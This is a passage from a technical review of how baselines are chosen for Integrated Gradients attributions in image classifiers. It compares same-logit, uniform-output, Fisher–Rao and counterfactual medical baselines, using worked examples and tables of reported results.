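| (2, 2) | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 16 | 10 | 6 |

For the input (1.5, 1.5), two thirds of the path lies in the lower piece, so the average gradient for x₁ is ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 3 = 5/3. Multiplying by 1.5 gives an attribution of 2.5. For (4, 4), a quarter of the path lies in the lower piece. All three inputs are in the upper piece, where f is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂, yet IG attributes more to x₂ at (1.5, 1.5) and more to x₁ at (4, 4).

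Akhtar and Jalwana use a version with different weights. For their function, the straight-line integrals are (3, 4.5) at (1.5, 1.5) and (13, 7) at (4, 4). Replacing each 3 above with 4 gives the same results. Their paper prints other values, but the ranking still flips, so the error doesn't affect their point.

A bigger oddity is that the function jumps. The paths in the table avoid the jumps only because they pass exactly through the corner at (1, 1). A path from (0, 0) to (4, 2) crosses the region where f is 0, and the IG scores come to 7 and 2.5, although the output there is 14. No ReLU network has jumps like this, but a small one can reproduce both pieces without them:

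h = x₁ + 3x₂ + 2 ReLU(x₁ − 1) − 2 ReLU(x₂ − 1)

IG gives h exactly the scores in the table, so the flip can occur in a real network. The flip also looks less strange in h, because h is the sum of a function of x₁ and a function of x₂, which makes each input's contribution unambiguous. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1.5 adds 2.5 to the output whatever x₂ is, and raising x₂ from 0 to 1.5 adds 3.5. IG correctly measures what each input added since the baseline. Its scores are counter-intuitive only to someone who wanted to know the effect of a small further change, which the gradient correctly measures.

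### When weak dependence and completeness can both hold

Srinivas and Fleuret proved that, in general, no attribution map can have both weak dependence and completeness. They define completeness more loosely than usual. It must be possible to compute the output, or its difference from the baseline's output, from the maps and the images, but the scores do not have to sum to that value.

The proof relies on a linear piece having D weights and one bias, while a map has only D scores. Under weak dependence, the map is a function of those D + 1 parameters. If that function is continuous, two different settings of the weights and bias must give the same map. (Without continuity, a score could encode the bias in its decimal places.) But two different linear functions must differ in output somewhere on the piece, so the map and the image are not enough to recover the output.

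A baseline in a different piece doesn't help, because the difference in output then depends on the difference between the two biases. Srinivas and Fleuret noted two exceptions, which they called corner cases. One is a network without biases. The other is a baseline in the same piece as the input, where the biases cancel:

F(x) − F(x') = w₁(x₁ − x'₁) + … + w_D(x_D − x'_D)

Akhtar and Jalwana turned the latter exception into a rule for choosing the baseline. They argue that a path attribution method satisfies both properties when the baseline and the input share a linear piece. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues make the same argument in *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) and redo the example with a nearby baseline. The scores are then proportional to (3, 1) at both (1.5, 1.5) and (4, 4).

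That result also holds only if the two inputs differ from their baselines by the same amount. Within a piece, the IG score of a pixel is wᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ), which still depends on the image. For the input (4, 4) and the baseline (3.9, 2), both in the upper piece, the scores are 0.3 and 2, so x₂ again scores higher. Yang and colleagues' proof leaves out the factor (xᵢ − x'ᵢ). Sharing a piece therefore makes the gradients weakly dependent, but the whole map is weakly dependent only if the differences are also fixed.

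Srinivas and Fleuret avoid the need for a baseline by giving scores to the biases as well as the pixels. For a ReLU network, the output equals the sum of each pixel times its gradient plus the sum of each bias times its gradient. These scores satisfy both properties, but they no longer form a single map of the image. To draw one, Srinivas and Fleuret add up rescaled maps from the network's layers, and they acknowledge that the resulting picture cannot have both properties.

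### How the algorithm builds the baseline

Finding the linear piece that contains a photograph is hard in a large network, so Akhtar and Jalwana use matching logits as a stand-in. Their algorithm has four operations:

1. Blur the input to get a starting image.
2. Change this image step by step until its logits match the input's.
3. Keep every pixel at least δ away from its value in the input.
4. Clip the pixel values to the valid range.

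The blurred copy is a reasonable starting point because it is close to the input but has lost some of its detail. Its logits will usually differ from the input's, so the algorithm has to keep changing it.

Without the minimum pixel difference δ, the search could return the input itself as the baseline. The logits would match perfectly, but every pixel would score zero. The minimum also makes the baseline differ by at least δ from black pixels, which a black baseline would match, and from pixels in a clear sky, which a blurred baseline would leave almost unchanged. For example, if brightness runs from 0 to 1, δ is 0.1, and a pixel is 0.60 in the input and 0.57 in the candidate baseline, the algorithm lowers the baseline pixel to 0.50.

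The operations can interfere with one another. A pixel at 0.95 in the input and 0.97 in the candidate would move to 1.05, and clipping would return it to 1.00, only 0.05 from the input. Moving thousands of pixels to satisfy δ can also change the logits. Both the logits and the pixel differences are therefore worth checking on the final image, not just during the search.

### The filter on path features

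Akhtar and Jalwana also criticize ordinary IG because an image classifier's output is often highest or lowest partway along the path. If the baseline represents absence, the output should be lowest at the baseline and highest at the input.

*Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (Choi, Duplessis and Belongie, 2024) reports the rank correlation between position on the path and the classifier's confidence. The correlation is 1 if confidence rises all the way to the input. For IG it averaged 0.69 on ResNet-18 and 0.88 on a Swin transformer, but only 0.28 on a small EfficientNet. Many paths evidently include long stretches where confidence falls as the image gets closer to the input.

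Akhtar and Jalwana add a filter that compares the sign of each pixel's gradient at each point on the path with its sign at the input. A gradient counts towards the score only if the two signs agree.

The filter generally breaks completeness. Suppose that only one pixel changes, and the output rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the path and then falls to 0.4. IG gives the pixel 0.4. The gradient at the input is negative, so the filter discards the first half and leaves a score of −0.6. The scores would still sum to F(x) − F(x') if the discarded terms cancelled, or if the filter had nothing to discard because the whole path lay in one linear piece, where the gradient is constant. The filter therefore preserves completeness mainly when the baseline is already adequate and the filter isn't needed.

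### Results

Akhtar and Jalwana tested the method on 2,500 ImageNet images using DiffID, which Yang and colleagues had proposed in the hope that subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score would partly cancel the side effects of altering images. On ResNet-50 the results were:

| Method | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|
| IG | 0.3711 |
| Akhtar and Jalwana's method, black baseline | 0.3809 |
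| Akhtar and Jalwana's method, their own baseline | 0.5311 |

With a black baseline, the rest of the method improved on IG by only about 0.01. Switching to the new baseline added another 0.15, or 94% of the total gain. The baseline clearly matters most, though the filter may help more with the new baseline than with a black image. Akhtar and Jalwana also report consistent gains on DenseNet and VGG networks and on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs.

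If the baseline and input have the same logits, the IG scores sum to about zero before filtering. The maps still do well on insertion and deletion because these metrics use only the order in which the scores rank the pixels.

The order of the scores can still be informative if there are enough pixels. Two are not enough, because any baseline with the same output gives them equal and opposite scores. With four pixels of weights 3, 1, −1 and −3, a baseline that is darker than the input by δ at each pixel has the same output and gives scores of 3δ, δ, −δ and −3δ, which are in the same order as the weights.

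But a baseline that is brighter by δ at each pixel also has the same output, and it reverses the sign of every attribution and their whole order. Neither the matching logits nor δ gives a reason to choose one baseline over the other. The direction of the difference at each pixel depends on where the blur and the search happen to leave it, so the signs in such a map are hard to interpret.

### Real photographs as nearby baselines

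Yang and colleagues used real photographs as baselines instead of constructed images. Their method, Local Path Integration (LPI), runs the training images through the classifier and groups them by their logits. To explain an input, it finds the input's group, picks representative images from it and averages the attributions over paths that start at those images.

LPI was compared with other methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Expected Gradients takes its baselines at random from the whole training set. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

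| Method | VGG-16, insertion | VGG-16, deletion | ResNet-34, insertion | ResNet-34, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.227 | 0.227 | 0.355 | 0.356 |
| Plain gradient | 0.418 | 0.204 | 0.487 | 0.175 |
| IG, black baseline | 0.425 | 0.222 | 0.489 | 0.425 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.443 | 0.180 | 0.526 | 0.259 |
| Adversarial Gradient Integration | 0.484 | 0.184 | 0.531 | 0.278 |
| LPI | 0.487 | 0.175 | 0.547 | 0.257 |

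LPI has the best score in three of the four columns. It also does better with five baseline images than Expected Gradients does with 20, which suggests that choosing baselines by their logits is worthwhile.

This only weakly supports using a baseline with the same output, though. Yang and colleagues divided the training images into nine groups for VGG-16 and seven for ResNet-34. With 1,000 classes, that is more than 100 classes per group on average, so many of the baselines probably show a different kind of object and satisfy the class condition. Adversarial Gradient Integration, which moves to another class, scored within 0.003 of LPI on insertion for VGG-16, so a baseline doesn't have to be in the target class to score well on this measure.

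### Whether matching logits finds the right piece

Two images can have the same logits but lie in different linear pieces of the network. In the network h above, the input (1.5, 1.5) and the baseline (2, ⅔) both give an output of 6, but the weights are (3, 1) at the input and (3, 3) at the baseline.

A real classifier has many logits to match, which rules out more images, but very different images can still share all of them. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an ImageNet network that can run backwards, with about the same accuracy as ResNet-18. They combined the 1,000 logits from one image with the rest of the network's final representation from another, then ran the network in reverse. This produced pictures that looked like the second image but had exactly the logits of the first. They got a similar, approximate result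 on an ordinary ResNet-152 by searching for an image with the required logits. Akhtar and Jalwana's search starts from a blurred copy of the input, so it is unlikely to end at a picture of something else, but matching the logits would not by itself prevent that.

Even when the input and baseline are in the same linear piece, the straight path between them can leave it, because a linear piece need not be convex, as *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) explains. The set of images that switch the same ReLUs on and off is always convex. For a ReLU network, one can therefore run the network on both images and compare the state of every ReLU. If they all match, the whole path is in one piece.

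Most baselines would probably fail this test, partly because of δ. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. Changing each by 0.1 moves the image a straight-line distance of about 39, compared with about 194 from black to a uniform mid-grey. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that, before training, the average number of pieces along a line is proportional to its length times the number of neurons. The shorter path would cross about a fifth as many pieces, which is still likely to be far more than one in a large network. Training changes the pieces, but it isn't normally designed to enlarge them. In *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) describe gradients as inherently unstable and propose a training method to enlarge the regions where they stay constant.

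If the baseline did share the input's linear piece, every gradient on the path would be the same, and one gradient times (x − x') would give the IG map exactly, without integration. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove a more general result in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*. It covers any attribution method that satisfies completeness, gives zero to features the model ignores, and adds the maps when two models are added. For a smooth model, the method's map equals a gradient times (x − x') plus a remainder that vanishes if the model is linear. They suggest that known faults of multiplying the gradient by the input, such as a tendency to detect edges, may carry over to all such methods.

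So the good results on ResNet-50 probably don't come from staying in one piece. They more likely come from averaging gradients over many pieces close to the input, which smooths out their noise, and from δ, which prevents any pixel from dropping out. This is still a reason to prefer a nearby baseline. Sarpong and Commey give another, which is that a path from black starts among images unlike any in the training data, where training has not constrained the gradients.

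### Which question each baseline answers

A baseline close to the input can bring back the saturation problem that IG was meant to solve. For the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, every baseline from 1 upwards has the same output as the input. The gradient is zero between any of these baselines and the input, so IG gives x a score of zero, just as the plain gradient does. Logits don't flatten out the way probabilities do, so this is less severe in practice, but a feature can still saturate inside the network.

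Choi and colleagues also use a nearby baseline but don't require its output to equal the input's. They cite weak dependence as a reason to limit the distance between baseline and input, and they also want confidence to rise along the path. Their method first adjusts the network's weights slightly so that it gets worse at recognising the target class in this image. It then searches near the input for an image whose output from the original network matches the adjusted network's output for the input. The target-class output is therefore lower at the baseline than at the input, which leaves a difference to divide among the pixels. The rank correlation between position on the path and confidence rose to 0.97 on ResNet-18 and 0.95 on the EfficientNet. However, a rising output doesn't guarantee that each pixel's gradient keeps its sign, because the rise depends only on the sum over all the pixels.

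A baseline with the same output as the input is useful to a developer who wants to know which pixels the classifier is sensitive to when a photograph changes slightly. It is also useful for comparing two images that the classifier treats alike, such as the two photographs of one dog breed in the earlier example. A user who wants to know why the classifier gave a retinal scan a high probability of disease still needs a baseline with a low output, even though the path from that baseline to the scan will include gradients that don't apply at the scan itself.

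## Baselines for which the classifier is undecided

Even if a baseline has a low output for the target class, the classifier may favour another class, as when it labels a blurred killer whale "submarine". Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Baseline Computation for Attribution Methods Based on Interpolated Inputs*, propose a baseline for which the classifier favours no class. With 1,000 classes, they want each to have a probability of 0.001.

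A black image does not leave the classifier undecided. When Lerma and Lucas gave one to VGG19, an ImageNet classifier, the class probabilities ranged from 0.00001 to 0.076. The top classes were "matchstick" (0.076), "nematode" (0.057) and "digital clock" (0.03), perhaps because photographs of these things often have dark backgrounds.

Replacing a black baseline with a uniform-output one has little effect on the total that IG divides among the pixels. If the classifier gives a photograph's class a probability of 0.95, the total is usually about 0.95 with a black baseline and 0.949 with a uniform-output one. Even for a photograph of a matchstick, the total rises only from 0.874 to 0.949. Any larger effect would have to be on how IG splits the total.

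### Adjusting an image until its output is uniform

Lerma and Lucas start from the black image and change its pixels by gradient descent to minimise

λ × L_out + (1 − λ) × L_image

L_out is the largest gap between any class's probability and 0.001, so reducing it pulls the output towards uniform. L_image is the mean squared difference between the adjusted image and the black one, and it keeps the baseline near its starting point. λ is 0.9. For L_out, the largest gap worked better than mean squared error or cross-entropy.

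The adjusted image's probabilities ranged from 0.0001 to 0.0036, so the largest gap fell from 0.075 to 0.0026. The image still looked black, with pixel values between −5 and 5.25 on a scale from 0 to 255. (Negative values aren't valid in an image, and clipping them to zero could disturb the output.)

Lerma and Lucas then compared the maps from the two baselines for one photograph, using a variant of Grad-CAM that integrates gradients along the cross-fade. The maps were almost identical, which is unsurprising because the adjustment is tiny and fades out along the path as the photograph fades in. The new baseline also has the old one's colour blindness, since the killer whale's black pixels differ from it by at most about 2% of the brightness range.

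### The maximum entropy baseline

Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, chooses the baseline that maximises the entropy of the predicted probabilities, so the ideal output is again uniform. This baseline doesn't have to stay near a black image. Perez and colleagues choose the blur width with the same aim but consider only blurred copies.

Tan looks for a baseline on which the classifier is undecided because an image that looks uninformative to people can still be informative to the model. A black image, for example, is highly informative to a classifier that has learned to tell black images from white ones. The search runs once per network, and the resulting image serves as the baseline for every input. One version of the search lets each pixel take its own value, and another gives all pixels the same value.

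Tan first tested the single-value version on artificial tables in which the label depended on a known set of features. IG came closest to the right answer when the baseline was near the value with the highest entropy. Knowing the right answer makes this evidence useful, but the data were so simple that most of the 10,000 rows were duplicates.

The correct attributions for handwritten digits are unknown, so Tan combined the maps from 17 attribution methods and used the result as an approximation. The best single-value baseline again tended to lie near the entropy peak. When the peak was far from zero, the best baseline shifted in the same direction, though not always as far. This is weaker evidence, because IG was one of the 17 methods and the others could share its errors.

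The last test removed pixels with positive attributions and measured how much the classifier's confidence fell. The table gives Tan's average scores for some of the baselines; higher is better.

| Baseline for IG | Digits, fully connected network | Digits, convolutional network | Small colour photographs, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random map) | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.322 |
| All zeros | 0.272 | 0.531 | 0.383 |
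| Black | 0.250 | 0.504 | 0.381 |
| Blurred copy | 0.274 | 0.517 | 0.379 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.274 | 0.493 | 0.451 |
| Maximum entropy, single value | 0.277 | 0.542 | 0.390 |
| Maximum entropy, free pixels | 0.321 | 0.511 | 0.445 |

A maximum entropy baseline clearly outperformed the others only on the fully connected network. The test also favours this baseline, because removed pixels take their values from it and the score depends on entropy. Even so, Gaussian noise did slightly better on the colour photographs.

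Another difficulty is that many images can have the same undecided output. With 1,000 classes, a uniform output imposes only 999 conditions on the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) makes the same point about a single-layer network, where infinitely many inputs give the neutral output. Lerma and Lucas's second loss settles the choice by favouring images near black. Without such a term, the result depends on where the search starts.

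### The decision boundary and the sign of a score

With two classes, a baseline with uniform output lies on the decision boundary, where the target's margin over the other class is zero. So if F is the margin, the IG scores from that baseline sum to the input's margin.

Suppose a classifier sorts two-pixel images into "light" and "dark", and its margin for "light" is 10x₁ + 10x₂ − 10. The input (0.9, 0.4) has a margin of 3, so the probability of "light" is 0.95. Because the margin is linear, each pixel's score for a baseline x' is 10 × (xᵢ − x'ᵢ).

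| Baseline | Position | First pixel | Second pixel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Deep in "dark" | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | On the boundary | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| (0.75, 0.25) | Boundary point nearest the input | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

Moving the baseline from black to mid-grey cuts the total from 13 to 3 and changes the second pixel's score from 4 to −1. (In probabilities, the total falls from 0.95 to 0.45.) Both maps are correct, because the second pixel is brighter than black, which counts towards "light", but darker than mid-grey, which counts towards "dark".

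Starting from a tie makes the signs easier to interpret, since each one shows which class the pixel moved the classifier toward. But the sign still depends on which boundary point the user picks, as the bottom row shows, where the baseline is also a tie but the second pixel's score is positive.

Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, try to settle this by also requiring that the baseline lie within the range of the data and be the nearest such boundary point to the input. They have medical uses in mind. If a network uses the volume of the hippocampus to distinguish Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, a doctor will want to know whether a larger volume points towards health or disease.

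Their Informed Baseline Search finds boundary points for a two-class network as follows:

1. Start from a data point and run the classifier.
2. Pick a random example of the class that is currently losing and move towards it. The step is larger the further the probability is from ½.
3. Repeat, with steps that can shrink over time, until the probability is ½ to within a set precision.

Repeating the search gives a collection of boundary points, from which the user takes the one nearest the input.

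Morasso and colleagues tested the method on four synthetic datasets. Two had two features, one had three, and one consisted of 2,500 simulated brain images in which 53 of 5,290 pixels carried information about the class. On the two-feature datasets, the search found the same boundary as SplineCAM, which computes it exactly. In the examples they show, IG scores were all positive when the baseline was the nearest boundary point, and mixed in sign when the baseline was distant or random.

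For a linear classifier, the geometry guarantees the all-positive scores, so they aren't evidence of a good baseline, although they have been treated as such. The shortest route from an input x to the boundary runs along the weights w, so the baseline x' satisfies x − x' = t × w for some number t, and pixel i scores wᵢ × t × wᵢ = t × wᵢ². For an input in the target class, this can't be negative, even if the pixel is evidence against the class. The ranking of the pixels is also the same for every such image, so the map describes the classifier well but gives little information about the particular photograph.

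The doctor therefore can't tell from the sign of the score in which direction a larger hippocampal volume moves the prediction. Morasso and colleagues recommend examining the two factors of the IG score separately: the difference from the baseline and the average gradient. If F is the output for "healthy", a positive average gradient means that a larger volume pushes the prediction towards "healthy". This is a sensible way to answer the doctor's question, although a linear classifier's gradient is the same from any baseline.

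They acknowledge that they used only synthetic data. With photographs, moving towards random training examples would produce something like a multiple exposure, which may be unlike any image in the training data even though it is made from real photographs.

### FRInGe: choosing an output instead of an image

In FRInGe, Martino and Tschiatschek's method, the user specifies a target output instead of a baseline image. The target is the uniform distribution by default, and the algorithm changes the input until the classifier's output is close to it.

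FRInGe defines the path between the two outputs using Fisher–Rao geometry, which measures how easy it is to tell two probability distributions apart. Because probabilities sum to 1, their square roots are the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1. FRInGe draws the shortest arc on this sphere from the classifier's output for the input to the uniform distribution and marks waypoints along it. With two classes and a starting probability of 0.95, the probability at the halfway point is 0.77, whereas a straight line would give 0.725.

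The algorithm then alters the image step by step so that the classifier's output follows the waypoints. It limits how much the prediction and the pixels can change at each step, and it penalises rough patterns. Finally, it integrates the gradient of the target's logit along the resulting sequence of images.

The last image the algorithm reaches still serves as the baseline, and the scores sum to the difference in logit between that image and the input. The classifier's output on this baseline may be far from uniform. Without the limit on pixel changes, the average KL divergence from uniform was 0.15 on ResNet-18 but 2.4 on ResNet-50. A divergence of 2.4 corresponds to being undecided among about 90 classes instead of 1,000. Applying the limit tended to increase the divergence.

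Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with other attribution methods on about 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Besides insertion and deletion, they used a magnitude-aligned insertion score, which also checks whether the share of attribution restored matches the share of confidence regained. FRInGe had the best average on this score for five of the six networks, all except VGG-19. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 and VGG-19.

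| Network and method | Magnitude-aligned insertion (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, IG | 0.516 | 0.481 | 0.226 |
| ResNet-50, Blur IG | 0.619 | 0.621 | 0.128 |
| ResNet-50, FRInGe | 0.648 | 0.581 | 0.161 |
| VGG-19, IG | 0.479 | 0.450 | 0.170 |
| VGG-19, Blur IG | 0.596 | 0.567 | 0.098 |
| VGG-19, FRInGe | 0.588 | 0.503 | 0.119 |

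FRInGe beats IG throughout the table, but probably not because the classifier is undecided about its reference. When Martino and Tschiatschek removed the penalties on rough patterns and retuned the method, its insertion and deletion scores were worse than IG's on all six networks. On ResNet-50, its insertion score fell to 0.403.

FRInGe-B, a simpler version of FRInGe, requires only that the target's probability fall to 1/1000, and the other classes can share the remaining probability unevenly. It had better insertion and deletion scores than FRInGe on five of the six networks, though usually a lower magnitude-aligned insertion score. Making the classifier undecided among the other 999 classes therefore seems to add little on the standard tests.

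FRInGe is also slow. It took 5 to 22 times as long as IG with 300 steps, and more than five minutes per image on ResNet-152.

### Neutral or merely adversarial?

A classifier can be undecided because an image contains no evidence for any class, or because small changes to the pixels have cancelled the evidence that is there. Only the first kind of image represents the absence of evidence well.

Martino and Tschiatschek give an example of the second. They made ResNet-18's output follow the waypoints for one photograph without Fisher–Rao step directions or a roughness penalty. The entropy rose substantially, but the photograph looked almost unchanged. A person would still see the object in this "undecided" image, so it is an adversarial example. The map was speckled because it could only score the small differences between two nearly identical pictures.

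Penalising roughness helps make the changes to the image coherent, but it can work against the goal of a uniform output. In one example, penalising roughness in the image but not in the steps produced coherent patches, but the output's entropy rose by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. FRInGe penalises both, and in the same example its changes were coherent and entropy still increased.

Lerma and Lucas's baseline is probably adversarial too, because changes of about 2% in brightness were enough to even out the classifier's output across classes. This does less harm when the search starts from black, since the result is still essentially a black image with no object in it. Their nearly identical maps suggest that such a search also has little benefit.

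One could test an optimised baseline by blurring it slightly, adding faint noise or giving it to a second network. If the output then strongly favours some class, the tie between classes depended on a fragile pattern. Tan's single-value baseline can't contain such a pattern, because the search adjusts only one number. But there may be no single value that gives a uniform output, and pixels that match the baseline's shade will receive no attribution.

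An image that passes these checks may still not represent absence. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) points out that in medical images, low evidence for a class doesn't guarantee a meaningful absence of it. For example, an image that leaves a classifier undecided about eye disease may not look like a healthy retina.

*Back to the Baseline* (2025) agrees with Tan that emptiness depends on the model, but suggests looking for an image that produces zero activations at the network's head, its final stage. The drawback is that such an image, though empty in this sense, may be far from every training image in the network's representation.

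### Should the input alone determine the baseline?

Cui and Fan would avoid these problems by ignoring the classifier's output when choosing the baseline. They compare a baseline to the road against which we measure a car's speed. They argue that people describe a picture relative to a black one by default, and that both people and models process images through pixel values, whose natural starting point is zero.

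The claim that working backwards from an output to an image is almost impossible is too strong, since Lerma and Lucas came close to a uniform output on VGG19. The harder problem is choosing among the many images that would produce such an output. A fixed black image has the advantage that everyone knows what it looks like, and it contains no hidden pattern introduced by a search.

But colour blindness is a serious problem for the claim that zero is the natural choice. The earlier model responds to a dark pixel next to a bright one, yet the dark pixel gets no credit when the baseline is black. Cui and Fan's statement that the difference between an image and a black one is essentially the image itself is therefore true of the pixel values, but not of the evidence the classifier uses. Sarpong and Commey call the zero baseline "often pathological" for this kind of reason.

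The color that zero represents also depends partly on how a program stores images. Suppose a program inverts the brightness values of the same two pixels, so that 0 means white, and someone adjusts the model to match. The model still makes the same prediction for every picture, but the all-zero baseline is now white, so the dark pixel gets the whole score instead of none of it. Preprocessing also changes what zero represents in Tan's tests on digits, where black is −0.42 and white is 2.82. An all-zero image there is dark grey, so the table has separate rows for "all zeros" and "black".

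Cui and Fan judge maps by how closely the scores add up to the change in output, but every baseline can pass that test. Kim and colleagues used a test that does distinguish baselines and found that IG did worse with a zero image than with an average-colour or blurred one.

Cui and Fan also allow any other image as the baseline, as long as the user reads the map as explaining the difference between the two images and their outputs. This rule is much easier to defend than the preference for zero. It also permits a baseline for which the classifier is undecided, but the user should look at that baseline before relying on the map, because a uniform output doesn't show what the image contains.

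## Baselines taken from the opposite class

An image that leaves a classifier undecided about eye disease may not look like a healthy retina, so one could use an image of a healthy retina as the baseline instead. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger and colleagues generate a healthy version of the patient's own scan. This counterfactual baseline is realistic and resembles the input, but the classifier puts it in the opposite class.

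### When the disease is a missing signal

The clearest case for such a baseline comes from manometry, which measures pressure in the oesophagus while a patient swallows. Sensors on a catheter produce a pressure map, in which dark areas mean low pressure. A healthy swallow sends a wave of pressure down the oesophagus, but in several disorders the wave is weak or absent, so disease appears as a dark area where a bright one should be. A collapsed lung can also appear as a dark region on a chest X-ray.

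Suppose a classifier's output for "no contraction" is 1 − w/0.7, where w is the brightness where the wave should be and 0.7 is the value of w in a healthy recording. The patient's recording has w = 0, so the output is 1. A black baseline also has w = 0 and an output of 1, so it is in the target class too, and the dark area gets an attribution of zero.

A blurred copy does little better. If light from nearby features raises w to 0.05, the dark area scores only 0.07. Uniform noise averages 0.5 and scores about 0.71, but a real classifier was never trained on recordings full of noise, so its gradients there may mean little. Noise also differs from the recording everywhere, which spreads attribution over areas unrelated to the disease. With a healthy baseline, where w = 0.7, the dark area gets the full score of 1.

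*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) notes a related problem with methods that hide parts of an image: they are less informative about a scan in which the classifier found no tumour. The paper also uses counterfactual images to address this.

Geiger and colleagues require a medical baseline to look realistic, be close to the input and produce a low output for the target class. Zhuo and Ge set almost the same conditions. A black image is neither realistic nor close to the input, and in the manometry example it doesn't produce a low output either. A scan of another patient who is healthy is realistic and produces a low output, but it differs from the input in anatomy as well as disease.

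### What a perfect counterfactual would do

Geiger and colleagues define a perfect counterfactual x* as an image that differs from the input only in the diseased pixels and has a neutral prediction. They prove that with x* as the baseline, IG gives all of the attribution to those pixels. Every other pixel has xᵢ − x*ᵢ = 0 and scores zero, so by completeness the diseased pixels' scores must sum to F(x) − F(x*).

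Real counterfactuals are imperfect, so a second proposition limits how far the map from any baseline b can be from the ideal one:

‖IG(x; b) − IG(x; x*)‖ ≤ (½L‖x − x*‖ + G) × ‖b − x*‖

Here ‖ ‖ is straight-line distance, L limits how fast the gradient can change from one image to another, and G is the largest gradient of any pixel along the paths. The bound grows in proportion to the baseline's distance from x*.

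Replacing x* with b has two effects, which the proof bounds separately. First, it changes the pixel differences. Each change is multiplied by a gradient of at most G, so together they contribute at most G‖b − x*‖. Second, it moves the path. At position α, the two paths are (1 − α)‖b − x*‖ apart, so their gradients differ by at most L(1 − α)‖b − x*‖. Averaging 1 − α over the path gives the ½, and multiplying by the pixel differences gives the factor ‖x − x*‖.

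This is only an upper limit, so a closer baseline can still produce a worse map. For example, if the lesion is small, the input itself is much closer to x* than a black image is, so its bound is smaller, but using it as the baseline gives a blank map. A baseline therefore still needs a low output, however close it is to x*. The bound also assumes that the gradient never jumps, which isn't true of ReLU networks.

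To test the effect of distance, Geiger and colleagues added a tumour-shaped object to half of a set of healthy brain scans and trained a classifier to detect it. Each altered scan therefore has an exact counterfactual, the original scan. As they changed the baseline from the original scan to generated approximations of it and then to a black image, the attribution maps matched the object's location less and less well.

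### Generating a healthy version

For real patients the exact counterfactual is unknown, so Geiger and colleagues generate an approximation in two ways. The first uses a variational autoencoder. This has an encoder that compresses an image into a short code and a decoder that turns a code back into an image. The procedure is:

1. Encode the patient's image.
2. Decode the code and run the classifier on the result.
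3. Adjust the code by gradient descent to make the classifier more confident that the image is healthy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until that confidence reaches 0.99, or for at most 50 rounds, and use the last decoded image as the baseline.

Nothing in the search explicitly keeps the result close to the input. It relies on starting from the patient's own code and stopping early.

The second generator is a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from an image given a label such as "healthy". The program adds noise to the patient's scan, which hides the detail but keeps the coarse structure, and then removes the noise step by step under the label "healthy". At each step the model predicts the noise with and without the label, and the program multiplies the difference by 7 or 15 to strengthen the label's effect. Finally, it moves areas that changed only slightly back towards the original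 scan.

The diffusion model never uses the classifier being explained, which makes it more independent than the autoencoder. But the procedure doesn't guarantee that the classifier will classify the result as healthy, so a user should check the class condition.

Training the autoencoder took about 30 to 65 minutes on one GPU, and training the diffusion model took 11 to 41 hours. Generating one baseline then took 2.4 seconds or less on average.

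### Results on medical scans

Geiger and colleagues trained a Swin transformer on each of three datasets and evaluated maps for 80 pressure recordings, 263 chest X-rays with collapsed lungs and 277 brain scans with tumours, all of which have the diseased region outlined. The table gives two measures for each dataset. PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve, is higher when the map ranks pixels inside the outline above those outside. "Outside" is the share of total attribution that falls outside the outline, so lower is better.

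| Baseline | Pressure, PR-AUC | Pressure, outside | X-ray, PR-AUC | X-ray, outside | Brain, PR-AUC | Brain, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.19 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| White | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Blurred, σ = 20 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| Uniform noise | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| 50 training images | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
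| Diffusion, one image | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Diffusion, 50 images | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Autoencoder, one image | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Autoencoder, 50 images | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

The counterfactual baselines clearly do best on the pressure recordings, where disease often means a missing signal. Their lead over the black baseline is smaller on the brain scans, probably because most of the tumours are bright and a black baseline can still highlight them. On the X-rays, the blurred baseline does about as well as the autoencoder, and even in the best map, 85% of the attribution falls outside the outline.

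The counterfactual baselines also do better on the third measure, mean squared error against the outline, but the differences are small. On the pressure recordings, the error ranges only from 0.0416 to 0.0485.

The blurred baseline may have performed poorly because the blur was too narrow. The images are 512 pixels wide, so σ = 20 corresponds to about 8.8 on a 224-pixel image, slightly less than the usual 10. A large tumour or a wide dark area would remain visible after such a blur, leaving little difference between the image and the baseline to attribute.

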